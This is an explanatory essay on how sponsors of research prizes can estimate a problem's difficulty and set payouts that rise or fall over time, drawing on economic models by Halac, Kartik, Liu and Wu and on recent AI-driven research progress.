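# Research prizes for problems of unknown difficulty: how the payout should change over time

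## What a research prize pays for, and why difficulty matters

A research prize is money offered for solving a stated problem. In 1714, Britain offered £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude to within 30 miles, one of the earliest examples in the British Department for Business and Trade's literature review *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023). A Yorkshire clockmaker responded by building the first marine chronometer. Sponsors have since offered prizes for a nonstop flight from New York to Paris, private spaceflight, better film recommendations and, more recently, solutions to problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

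The sponsor of a prize offers the money and sets the rules. A solver is any person, team or AI system that attempts the problem in the hope of payment. The rules include a winning condition, which is the test a submission must pass, and a payout schedule, which sets how much a solution earns depending on when it arrives. Many sponsors think hard about the winning condition but give little thought to the schedule and simply offer a fixed sum. That works if the sum happens to match the difficulty of the problem, which is usually what the sponsor knows least about.

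### Paying for effort and paying for results

Economists divide research funding into "push" and "pull". In *Innovation inducement prizes* (2012), Heidi Williams defines push funding as a subsidy for research inputs, with grants as the standard case, and pull funding as a reward for successfully developing a specific product. A grant pays for salaries and equipment before anyone knows the result, so if the project fails, the sponsor loses the money and the solver has still been paid. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes push funding as betting on particular innovators and research teams.

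Pull funding moves most of that risk to the solver, but how much depends on the form. An inducement prize promises money in advance for a stated result, so a solver who works for three years and fails gets nothing. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each qualifying result, such as each software flaw reported. A searcher risks less on any one attempt but is not paid for searches that find nothing. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to subsidise or buy a set quantity of a future product. The supplier carries the development risk and often the risk that nobody wants the product. A retroactive prize rewards finished work without having promised a specific sum, so the solver cannot know in advance whether any payment will come.

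A prize can shift to the winner even the risk that consumers will not want the product. In 1992, as Williams recounts, a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won the technical competition the next year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997, which protected the utilities from paying for a machine that did not sell. Sales fell short, and Whirlpool never collected the prize.

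A sponsor who offers a prize may have to make a large payment, but avoids the hard judgements of which team to back and what the work should cost. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a summary of the literature by a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, treats this as a main attraction. Prizes also remove the reason grant applicants have to exaggerate their prospects. However, solvers must find their own money until the prize is paid. Williams, citing the economist Paula Stephan, notes that academics may manage this only when the prize problem is close to research that somebody else already funds.

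### Tournaments and races

Prizes also differ in whether they fix the deadline or the quality standard. Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) studies research tournaments, in which solvers work until a set date and the best entry wins. It contrasts them with innovation races, in which "the quality standard is fixed, and the date of discovery is variable" (quoted in Halac, Kartik and Liu, *Contests for Experimentation*, 2016). The $1 million Netflix Prize was a race to improve the accuracy of the company's film recommendations by 10 percent. A contest for the best proposal received by the end of June is a tournament.

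Tournaments suit sponsors who can rank entries but cannot write down in advance what a good one looks like. Taylor started from the premise that ordinary research contracts are hard to enforce because sponsors cannot observe effort and courts cannot verify quality. Promising the winner a sum fixed in advance avoids both difficulties, but the sponsor may end up paying for the best of several poor entries. In a race, the sponsor pays only for a result that meets the required standard, but may wait forever to get one.

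Some contests fix both the date and the standard. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, asked teams to send a driverless vehicle across a desert course within a time limit, and no vehicle finished. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Prize Competitions* reports that five vehicles finished when DARPA ran the contest again in 2005. The first result therefore did not show that the task was impossible.

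Payout schedules matter most in races, because there the date of success is open and the sponsor can make the sum depend on it.

### When a solver enters

A solver who cares only about money, and who judges gambles by their average result, works on a problem if

chance of winning × prize ≥ cost of the attempt.

Halac and colleagues use a version that splits the chance of winning into two factors. A single solver will work for one period if p × λ × w ≥ c, where p is the probability that the problem is feasible, λ is the chance of success in that period if it is feasible, w is the prize and c is the cost of the period's work.

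In a hypothetical contest, an attempt costs $100,000 and each team that tries has an independent 20 percent chance of success. If several teams succeed, a lottery picks the winner. Teams keep entering as long as the next team's expected winnings would cover its cost.

| Prize | Teams that enter | Chance of a solution | Total spent by teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| $500,000 | 1 | 20% | $100,000 |
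| $1 million | 8 | 83% | $800,000 |
| $2 million | 19 | 99% | $1.9 million |

With a $400,000 prize, a lone team's expected winnings are $80,000, less than the $100,000 the work costs, so nobody starts. The sponsor pays nothing but gets no solution, and may wrongly conclude that the problem is very hard. With a $2 million prize, the nineteenth team spends $100,000 to raise the chance of a solution by less than half a percentage point. Raising the prize from $1 million to $2 million makes sense only if the sponsor values a solution at more than about $7.4 million. If only one team had been capable of the work, the waste would have been plainer, because that team would have collected $2 million for work it would have attempted for a $500,000 prize.

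Taylor found that this kind of crowding makes free entry a mistake in tournaments, because each researcher works less as the number of rivals grows. Williams is less concerned about crowding, noting that several independent leads can be worth having when the problem is important and nobody knows which approach will work.

Each team's chance of success could also be 20 percent for a different reason. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the problem is feasible, and any team that tries a feasible problem succeeds 80 percent of the time. In this case, a $1 million prize draws two teams and yields a 24 percent chance of a solution. Doubling the prize draws four teams and adds one percentage point. No prize can raise the chance above 25 percent, because every team fails if the problem is infeasible. A sponsor who asks only one team for its odds cannot tell this case from the previous one.

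Real solvers also want things other than cash. Teams spent more than $100 million in pursuit of the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, according to the Department for Business and Trade review, and entrants in NASA's Centennial Challenges competed for prizes worth about a third of what it cost to win. The prize money alone cannot explain this spending. Publicity, credibility with investors and the right to keep one's patents also belong on the reward side of the inequality, and some of these go to losers too. A sponsor who changes the cash payout over time therefore adjusts only part of what solvers work for.

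### Three kinds of ignorance

In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that health workers in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents and need no more than two hours of training. Nobody claimed the prize. The policy adviser Thomas Kalil blamed the long list of requirements, but Williams points out that it is hard to know whether a larger sum would have produced the test. An unclaimed prize has at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

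If a problem is not feasible with the means available, a larger prize only draws more people into wasted work. But feasibility is rarely certain, and solvers lose confidence as attempts fail, so a sum that was enough to start them may not be enough to keep them going. A sponsor that still believes the problem can be solved then has a reason to raise the payout, while one that doesn't has a reason to close the offer and spend the money elsewhere.

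A prize may go unclaimed because the problem is feasible but the offer is too low. Solvers generally know their own costs better than the sponsor does, and in his 1983 analysis of prizes, patents and contracts, which Challenge Works summarises, Brian Wright makes this information gap central to the choice among them. The sponsor can start with a modest sum and raise it until somebody accepts, as in a reverse Dutch auction, where the buyer raises the offered price until a seller takes it.

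Or the problem may just take a long time to solve. Suppose a solver on a feasible problem has a 2 percent chance of success each month and spends $10,000 a month. A prize of $500,000 just covers the monthly cost on average, and the average wait for a solution is 50 months. A sponsor who expected a solution within two years and withdrew the prize after 24 months would have only about a 38 percent chance of getting one, even though the problem was feasible and the prize was large enough. The economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models difficulty in this sense, as an unknown rate of success, in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. In the model, a solver who has failed so far also cannot tell whether the approach is bad or the problem is hard.

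A flat payout schedule pays the same sum whenever the solution arrives. A rising schedule pays more the longer the problem stays open, and a falling schedule pays less. An expiring schedule pays only if the solution arrives by a deadline. Economists call a schedule frontloaded if it pays more for early success and backloaded if it pays more for late success.

None of these payout schedules handles all three kinds of ignorance. Raising the payout over time is a sensible way to discover an unknown cost, but a solver who already has the answer and fears no rival can withhold it while the payout grows. Lowering the payout encourages people to work faster, but it also drives away anyone working on a problem that needs longer than the sponsor guessed.

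### When a prize is better than a grant

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) lists three questions for a government funder: can it describe the work to be done, specify what a successful solution would be, and identify the people most capable of doing the work? A prize is the natural choice for a sponsor that can define success but doesn't know how to achieve it or who will. If only a few teams in the world could do the work, Renaissance Philanthropy advises a grant or a contract, because a competition would add overhead for little benefit.

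The answer must also be easy to check, and the verdict hard to dispute. Williams cites the Wolfskehl prize, offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as a case where a fixed technical standard makes problems unlikely. But a prize with a precise standard can still fail to achieve its purpose. The physicist Richard Feynman once offered $1,000 for a tiny working electric motor, hoping to prompt new methods of building very small things. An engineer built one within about a year using conventional tools, so the prize did not bring those new methods any closer.

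Open-ended basic research fails the test more thoroughly, because nobody can specify its discoveries in advance. Williams reports wide agreement that grants suit it better, and adds that prizes may encourage secrecy, whereas grants encourage publication. Few advocates of pull funding want it to replace grants. In Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, the interviewer quotes a 2020 paper arguing that pull funding should supplement direct support for research. The paper was co-written by Christopher Snyder, an economist who helped design a vaccine purchase commitment.

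### Do prizes cause research that would not have happened?

Sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes on a list that the consultancy McKinsey compiled in 2009. This proves little about whether the prizes caused the research, because sponsors tend to choose goals that others also think promising. For example, several firms were already investing in faster genome sequencing when the X Prize Foundation announced a $10 million prize for it. Measuring a prize's effect requires knowing what would have happened without the money, and Williams found "a very small evidence base" on that question.

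The best historical study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), matches the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual farm machinery competitions from 1839 to 1939 to British patent records. The society announced its target categories a year ahead and for some of the period rotated them by a strict scheme, which makes it less likely that the prizes merely followed fashionable fields. The prizes drew many more entrants and improved the quality of patents, and a shift of effort from other fields does not explain the gain. Williams, citing an earlier version of the study, reports that doubling the prize money was associated with a 4 percent increase in patents valuable enough for their owners to keep renewing, and one additional medal with an increase of 20 to 21 percent.

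A medal helped to sell ploughs, however. It may do less for someone working on a problem that has no customers.

Cash prizes seem to increase effort over short periods. Williams also describes a ten-day experiment in which more than 500 programmers worked on a NASA problem. A $1,000 prize nearly doubled performance, with the largest effect among the most skilled. But the task took only days, and nobody doubted that it could be done.

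Evidence that compares prizes with grants directly is even scarcer. According to the Department for Business and Trade review, which Challenge Works co-wrote, no known rigorous experiment had compared the two. The closest evidence is a simulation in *Learning When to Quit*, by Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino. They used successful and failed proposals for internet standards to estimate how researchers decide to abandon projects, then simulated a subsidy and a prize. On a fixed budget, the subsidy raised research output by more, while prizes did better under a wider accounting. In 2026, Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in promoting them, still described the causal evidence as emerging. None of these studies tested a prize whose value changed with the date of success.

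## Estimating difficulty before setting a price

To choose a prize that somebody will work for, a sponsor needs to estimate how likely it is that the problem can be solved, how quickly a solver would succeed if it can, and what a year of work costs. Each year of failed work makes it less likely that the problem can be solved, and the sponsor can calculate how much to lower that estimate.

### How failure changes the estimate

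Suppose a single solver works continuously on a problem that the sponsor believes is feasible with probability p0. On a feasible problem the solver succeeds at rate λ, so the chance of still having no solution after t years is e^(-λt). On an infeasible problem that chance is 100 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief after t years of failed work:

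p(t) = p0·e^(-λt) / (p0·e^(-λt) + 1 - p0)

The numerator is the probability that the problem is feasible and the solver has been unlucky. The denominator is that plus the probability that the problem is infeasible.

A solver who spends c a year can expect to win λ·p(t)·w a year, where w is the prize. The smallest prize that keeps the solver working is therefore

w(t) = c / (λ·p(t))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p0 = 0.5, λ = 0.5 a year and c = $100,000 a year. The solver needs a prize of about $400,000 to start. After two years of failure, the belief has dropped to 27 percent and the solver needs $744,000 to continue. After four years, the belief is 12 percent and the required prize is $1.68 million. The required prize rises only because success looks less likely, since the work has become no harder or more expensive.

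With the same numbers, a solver offered a flat prize of $744,000 will give up after two years. If a solution is worth $1 million to the sponsor, the sponsor should give up after about two years and nine months. At that point the belief has fallen to 20 percent, the prize needed to keep the solver working rises above $1 million, and further work is no longer worth its cost.

However, a sponsor can't simply publish w(t) as a payout schedule. The formula treats each stretch of work as a separate decision, but a solver who knows the prize will rise may prefer to wait.

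Several solvers produce evidence faster than one. In the two-solver model of Halac and colleagues, a failure by both solvers counts as two failures. With n independent solvers, the term e^(-λt) becomes e^(-nλt), so four teams that fail for one year should lower the belief as much as one team that fails for four years.

Solvers who use the same AI model may not be independent, though. In September 2026, a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra produced a proof, for an important class of cases, of an open conjecture about choosing among candidates who arrive one at a time. Before the paper was ready, another team posted the same result, using what *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) calls "an essentially identical approach". Teams with such similar approaches will probably also fail on the same problems, and a sponsor learns much less from ten such failures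 than from ten independent ones.

The success rate may be as uncertain as feasibility, and Wu models this case. Suppose the sponsor gives a 50 percent chance that the problem is infeasible, 25 percent that it is feasible with λ = 0.5, and 25 percent that it is feasible with λ = 0.1. After four years of failure, the belief in feasibility is still 29 percent, because the problem may just be slow to solve. But the solver needs a prize of about $2.1 million to continue, up from $667,000 at the start. Keeping anyone working on a problem can thus become very expensive even while the sponsor remains fairly hopeful about it.

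### When research gets cheaper

AI is lowering the cost of many kinds of research, which pushes the needed prize down while failure pushes it up. If the solver's yearly cost falls at rate g, the smallest sufficient prize becomes

w(t) = (c/λ)·[e^(-gt) + ((1-p0)/p0)·e^((λ-g)t)]

If g is greater than λ, both terms in the brackets shrink and the needed prize always falls. If g is less than λ, the second term grows and the prize eventually rises, however cheap research becomes. If the two are equal, the prize falls towards a floor, which is $200,000 with the numbers above. The table continues this example.

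| Years of failed work | Belief that the problem is feasible | Prize needed, constant cost | Prize needed, cost falls 26% a year (g = 0.3) | Prize needed, cost halves each year (g = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | 38% | $530,000 | $392,000 | $265,000 |
| 2 | 27% | $744,000 | $408,000 | $186,000 |
| 4 | 12% | $1.68 million | $505,000 | $105,000 |
| 6 | 5% | $4.22 million | $697,000 | $66,000 |

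The needed prize falls whenever g, the rate at which costs fall, is greater than λ·(1 - p(t)). While people are still optimistic, even a modest fall in costs outweighs the discouragement of failure. With g = 0.3, the needed prize falls for about ten months and then rises.

Falling costs also give solvers a reason to wait, since the same work will be cheaper next year. A constant prize may therefore attract nobody for a while, even though it looks more and more generous.

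The formula also assumes that every part of the cost falls at the same rate. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI has made research labour much more plentiful, but that a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later. Suppose that $80,000 of the yearly cost is labour, which halves in price each year, and $20,000 is computing, which doesn't get cheaper. The needed prize falls to about $297,000 after two years, then rises back above $400,000 by the fourth. A sponsor who looked only at the price of labour would expect the needed prize to keep falling.

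If AI makes a solver faster instead of cheaper, doubling λ to 1 while spending stays at $100,000 a year, the initial prize falls to $200,000. But two years of failure at double speed are as discouraging as four at the old speed, so after two years the solver needs a prize of $839,000, compared with $744,000 for the slower solver.

Good measurements of g are rare. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which a nonprofit that evaluates AI models randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The two models came out less than ten months apart, so the human time needed for this task fell at a rate of at least 0.7 a year, faster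 than the λ of 0.5 in the illustration. The 0.7 figure excludes the cost of running the models.

The rate of AI progress may be rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate assessment of Anthropic by METR. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

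A sponsor should be slow to apply such rates to problems that are harder to score than speeding up a program. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can handle at an 80 percent success rate were 33 times the figure from actual work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from Google. Costs could still be falling quickly despite this gap, but from a higher starting point, so a prize based on benchmark results alone could be far too small.

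### Recent errors in judging difficulty

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Each of these problems had carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Less than two years after the survey, AI had helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

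*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several forecasts, including the survey, with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

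Todd attributes part of the error to reading scores on a linear scale. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. A sponsor who sees the best system score 4 percent on a test may think a solution is many years away when it is only a few doublings away.

Forecasts of how long a task AI can handle have gone out of date within weeks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Horizons on software tasks had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour figure was rough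 because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model, and the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Human hours are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

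The matrix multiplication result of November 2026 shows how a sponsor can misjudge both feasibility and speed. The question was how the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and that decades of further work had lowered it only to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and showed in November that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

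If a sponsor had offered a prize in 2024 for bringing the exponent arbitrarily close to 2, expert advice would have supported a high p0, since Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that this was possible. But the true value of p0 was zero, so no prize could have bought a solution. A prize for proving that the exponent is greater than 2 would have looked hopeless by comparison. Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, but AI proved it less than two months after the October result.

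In a similar week for optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints, OpenAI solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls "the two big open problems" in the field. One was to find a long-sought type of efficient algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many edges one must follow to get between two corners of a many-dimensional solid. Researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that it is false.

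A prize for proving that conjecture would never have been claimed, but one that also accepted a disproof would have been. When a disproof is also valuable, a sponsor can remove much of the uncertainty about feasibility by writing the rules to accept either result.

These cases also suggest that past failures show how hard a problem was with the tools available at the time. The 50 years of slow progress on matrix multiplication showed how hard it was for mathematicians working without today's AI. If the tools change substantially, the sponsor should re-estimate p0 and λ and give the earlier failures much less weight.

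### What an unclaimed prize reveals

The belief formula uses years of failed work, but a sponsor usually sees only years without a winner. In the model of Halac and colleagues, the sponsor cannot see how much effort solvers make. In practice too, a sponsor who hears nothing may not know whether ten teams have failed or nobody has tried.

Suppose the sponsor thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that a solver has been working on the problem. With the earlier numbers, four years without a winner should then lower the sponsor's estimate that the problem is feasible from 50 percent to about 36 percent, rather than to 12 percent. If the sponsor knows that nobody has tried, that estimate shouldn't change.

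A flat prize also stops producing evidence once solvers give up. The solver in the first illustration quits a $744,000 prize after two years. If the prize stays open for ten years and nobody else enters, the sponsor has only two years of failed work as evidence, and should put the chance that the problem is solvable at 27 percent. Counting all ten years as failed work would put it below 1 percent, and could lead the sponsor to abandon a problem that is still worth funding.

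Publicity alone may not bring in solvers. In a comment on OscarD's *AI safety prizes* (2026), a reader, Austin, argues that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, which includes approaching them directly, giving fast feedback and making it easy to take part. This is one person's opinion, but as a precaution a sponsor can ask teams to register and report roughly how many hours they have worked, perhaps in return for a small payment. If few register, the sponsor needs to find out whether the price, the rules or a lack of publicity kept people away before drawing conclusions about the problem's difficulty.

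The reports have to cover the approaches tried as well as the hours spent. If three teams spend a year on the same method and fail, they have tested that method thoroughly but learned little about how hard the problem is.

### Where a first estimate can come from

Small errors in the inputs multiply. The starting prize in the illustration was $400,000, but if the true cost, success rate and belief could each be half or twice the sponsor's estimate, the right starting prize could be anywhere from $50,000 to $3.2 million. Usually the best a sponsor can do is narrow that range by using several sources that err in different directions.

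Records of past attempts are the cheapest source of evidence about difficulty. They usually make problems look too easy, because people publish successes and forget failures. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people give an idea of the size of this bias, since they average the times of only those who completed each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the estimated AI time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful attempts suggested. The estimated doubling time of those horizons changed by less than 10 percent, so records may be more reliable for trends than for levels.

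Famous open problems have the opposite bias. Everybody knows that they are hard to solve, but few people know how much work went into them or what tools were used. The best records show the failed attempts. Kalai mentions 16 official polymath projects between 2009 and 2021, in which mathematicians worked on problems together in public. A later sponsor can read their discussions to see which approaches people tried and where they got stuck, which a list of published papers can't show.

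Forecasts can cover problems with no such record. The recent errors suggest that a sponsor who asks superforecasters or academic experts will probably overestimate the difficulty of a problem suited to AI and offer too much. Potential solvers know their own costs better but have a reason to exaggerate them if the sponsor will use their estimates to set the prize.

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But a sponsor needs a conditional forecast, such as whether someone will solve the problem by 2029 if the prize is $1 million. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do well. A sponsor can at least ask the same question for several prize sizes to see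 whether a forecaster thinks the amount matters.

A small pilot round can show a sponsor what a month of work costs and whether capable people are willing to enter. METR's pilot is a useful model because everyone worked on the same task and the organisers counted active hours. A pilot gives much less evidence about whether the problem can be solved. With λ = 0.5, a month of failed work by one solver lowers the belief that it can be solved only from 50 to 49 percent. Ten independent teams working for three months without success would lower it to 22 percent, but at $100,000 per team per year they would cost $250,000, more than half the starting prize.

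Pilots also tend to make problems look easier than they are. Organisers choose pieces of the problem that fit into a few days and can be scored clearly, and AI does best on such tasks. The remaining work may mostly be deciding which pieces matter.

For problems that AI can attempt directly, a sponsor can run a very cheap first pilot by giving the problem to the best available models before announcing any price. Had someone offered a large prize for the conjecture that Verdugo's paper settled, the money might have gone to whoever first asked the right model. If the models fail, the sponsor has learned about the limits of this year's models and should repeat the test when better ones come out.

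## Paying one solver more for early or for late success

In the previous section's running example, a payout that only kept pace with the smallest sufficient prize would at first grow by 25 percent a year, which would give the solver a strong incentive to put off the work. Economists have worked out how to remove this incentive when there is only one solver and the sponsor cannot see the work. They have also found cases that call for a falling payout. A solver who might stop working needs a different schedule from one who works hard but sticks too long with a bad idea.

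### A solver who only decides whether to work

Wu considers a solver who has only one approach. Both sides know the approach is valid, but the solver doesn't know how quickly it will produce a solution. The solver chooses how hard to work, and effort is costly. On success, the sponsor pays a share of the solution's value, so a prize of $600,000 for a solution worth $1 million is a share of 60 percent. As time passes without success, both sides grow more pessimistic about how quickly the approach will work, and Wu proves that the best share rises for as long as the solver works.

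Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, give a rule for calculating such a schedule when the project may be infeasible:

payout now = (1 - D) × smallest prize that covers this period's work + D × next period's payout

D is what a dollar paid next period is worth to the solver today. In the last period the payout is the smallest sufficient prize, and the sponsor works backwards from there to set the earlier payouts. The solver is then indifferent at every date between working now and waiting. The table applies the rule to the running example, with a two-year contract and a payout that the sponsor adjusts continuously.

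| Years of failed work | Smallest prize that covers work at that moment | Payout if the solver discounts at 10% a year | Payout if the solver discounts at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $706,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 | $530,000 | $732,000 | $695,000 |
| 2 | $744,000 | $744,000 | $744,000 |

The payout rises over time, but by only about 5 percent in two years for a patient solver. Patient solvers lose little by waiting, so the early payout has to be nearly as large as the late one. If the solver doesn't discount the future, the payout is a flat $744,000. Because the sponsor can't check whether the solver is working, it pays about $300,000 more for an immediate success than that first stretch of work required.

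### A solver who also chooses what to try

In most research problems, the solver decides what to try as well as how hard to work. In Wu's main model, the solver starts with no approach and pays a cost c to think of one. Here c is a fraction of the solution's value, not a yearly cost of work. Each approach is valid with probability ν0 and otherwise flawed, and the solver can't tell which. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at rate λE if the problem is easy and at a lower rate λH if it is hard. The solver initially thinks the problem is hard with probability δ0. If λH is zero, a hard problem is infeasible.

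When the solver knows how difficult the problem is, the best strategy is to work on one approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good and pay for another. When the difficulty is unknown, the solver sometimes goes back to old approaches, because a failure may mean that the approach is flawed or only that the problem is hard.

In one of Wu's examples, three quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem (λE = 2, λH = 1). The solver sets the first approach aside at time 1.06, having had no success. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the approach is valid has then fallen from 75 to 41 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50 to 60 percent. The solver gives a second approach the same amount of time, also without success. The chance that the problem is hard is now 69 percent.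 This makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, so the chance that it is valid rises to 43 percent. The greater chance of a hard problem also makes a third approach less attractive. The solver therefore divides the next period between the two old approaches and pays for a third only at time 2.25.

If even a hard problem can be solved, the solver in this model keeps trying new approaches until one succeeds, even if the problem would not have been worth starting had the solver known it was hard. After a long run of failure, the approaches tried so far are almost certainly all flawed, and the solver learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from failing with a flawed approach. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore drifts back towards its starting point, where trying a new approach was worthwhile. If a hard problem cannot be solved at all, the solver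 tries only a limited number of approaches.

### Why a falling share encourages exploration

Suppose the sponsor offers this solver a share of the solution's value. In this version of the model, working costs the solver nothing, and both want success as soon as possible. But the solver bears the whole cost of each new approach and receives only part of the value, so the solver spends too long on each approach before trying another. The sponsor can't correct this by contract, because it sees only whether the problem has been solved.

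To study payouts that change over time, Wu replaces the count of approaches with a continuous quantity x, the breadth of the search. After time t the solver has spent t/x on each approach. If the difficulty is known, the chance of a solution by then is

F = 1 - exp(-ν0·x·(1 - e^(-λt/x)))

The term ν0·x is the expected number of valid approaches in the search, and the part in brackets is the chance that any one of them has succeeded by now.

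Wu plots a case in which λ = 1, c = 0.5, ν0 = 0.85 and the discount rate r is 1. The table gives the results of several constant shares in this case, calculated from Wu's formulas for a solution worth $1 million. Money received one unit of time later is worth about 63 percent less, so a unit is ten years for a sponsor who discounts at 10 percent a year.

| Constant share | Time spent on each approach | Average wait for a solution | Sponsor's expected gain |
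|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Solver never starts | No solution | $0 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 7.1 | $50,000 |
| 66% | 4.0 | 4.8 | $59,100 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.8 | $52,000 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 3.2 | $24,000 |

A solver who kept the whole value would spend only about 2.2 units on each approach and find a solution after 2.9 units on average. The sponsor does best with a share of about 66 percent, even though the search is then slower.

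The sponsor can do slightly better by letting the share fall. In Wu's solution, the incentive to explore at any moment equals

current share - (rate at which the share is rising) / r

With r = 1, a share of 65 percent that is falling by one percentage point per unit of time motivates the solver as much as a constant 66 percent. If the share were rising at that rate, it would motivate the solver only as much as a constant 64 percent. A falling share puts the solver under time pressure, so the sponsor gets the same incentive while paying a smaller share.

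The sponsor wants that pressure early because an approach that the solver opens now can produce a solution at any later date. Wu shows that the best share therefore falls steadily towards c/ν0. The solver will not explore below that level, since widening the search costs c and yields valid approaches at rate ν0. In the plotted case, the share starts at about 67 percent, reaches 62 percent at time 10 and approaches 59 percent.

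In older models of employment contracts, by contrast, the employer postpones rewards. Wu explains that effort in those models raises output only in the period when the worker exerts it, so the employer has no special reason to want effort early.

The sponsor must be able to commit to the falling share. If it can set only the current share and must choose again at every moment, Wu finds an equilibrium in which the share stays constant, because with a known difficulty the sponsor faces the same choice each time. But commitment is worth little in this example. By the same formulas, the best falling share earns the sponsor only about $100 more than the best constant one. Setting a constant share of 60 percent instead of 66 loses about $9,000, so a sponsor in this position should focus on the size of the payout before how it changes over time.

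### When failure also suggests that the problem is hard

When difficulty is unknown, the sponsor again has a reason to pay more for late success. Each failure makes the solver less willing to pay for another approach, while the sponsor, who doesn't bear that cost, still wants the search to continue. Raising the solver's share over time keeps the solver searching. But a rising share also weakens the incentive to explore now, so the sponsor has to compensate by making the share larger throughout.

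Whether the best contract pays more for early or late success depends on how likely the problem is to be hard. Wu plots several cases in which a hard problem is impossible (λE = 3, λH = 0, ν0 = 0.9, c = 0.3). When the problem initially has a 30 percent chance of being impossible, the best contract pays more for later success.

If a hard problem can be solved but only very slowly, the share can change direction twice. Wu's example keeps the same values except that λH = 0.05 and the solver initially sees only a 5 percent chance that the problem is hard. At first the share falls, much as it would on a problem known to be easy. The failures so far have to be 19 times as likely on a hard problem as on an easy one before the solver considers the two equally probable. As this evidence builds up, the sponsor raises the share to keep the discouraged solver exploring. Once there is little left to learn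 about difficulty, the share falls again towards c/ν0, here one third. Wu proves that the share eventually approaches this limit from above whenever even the hard problem can be solved.

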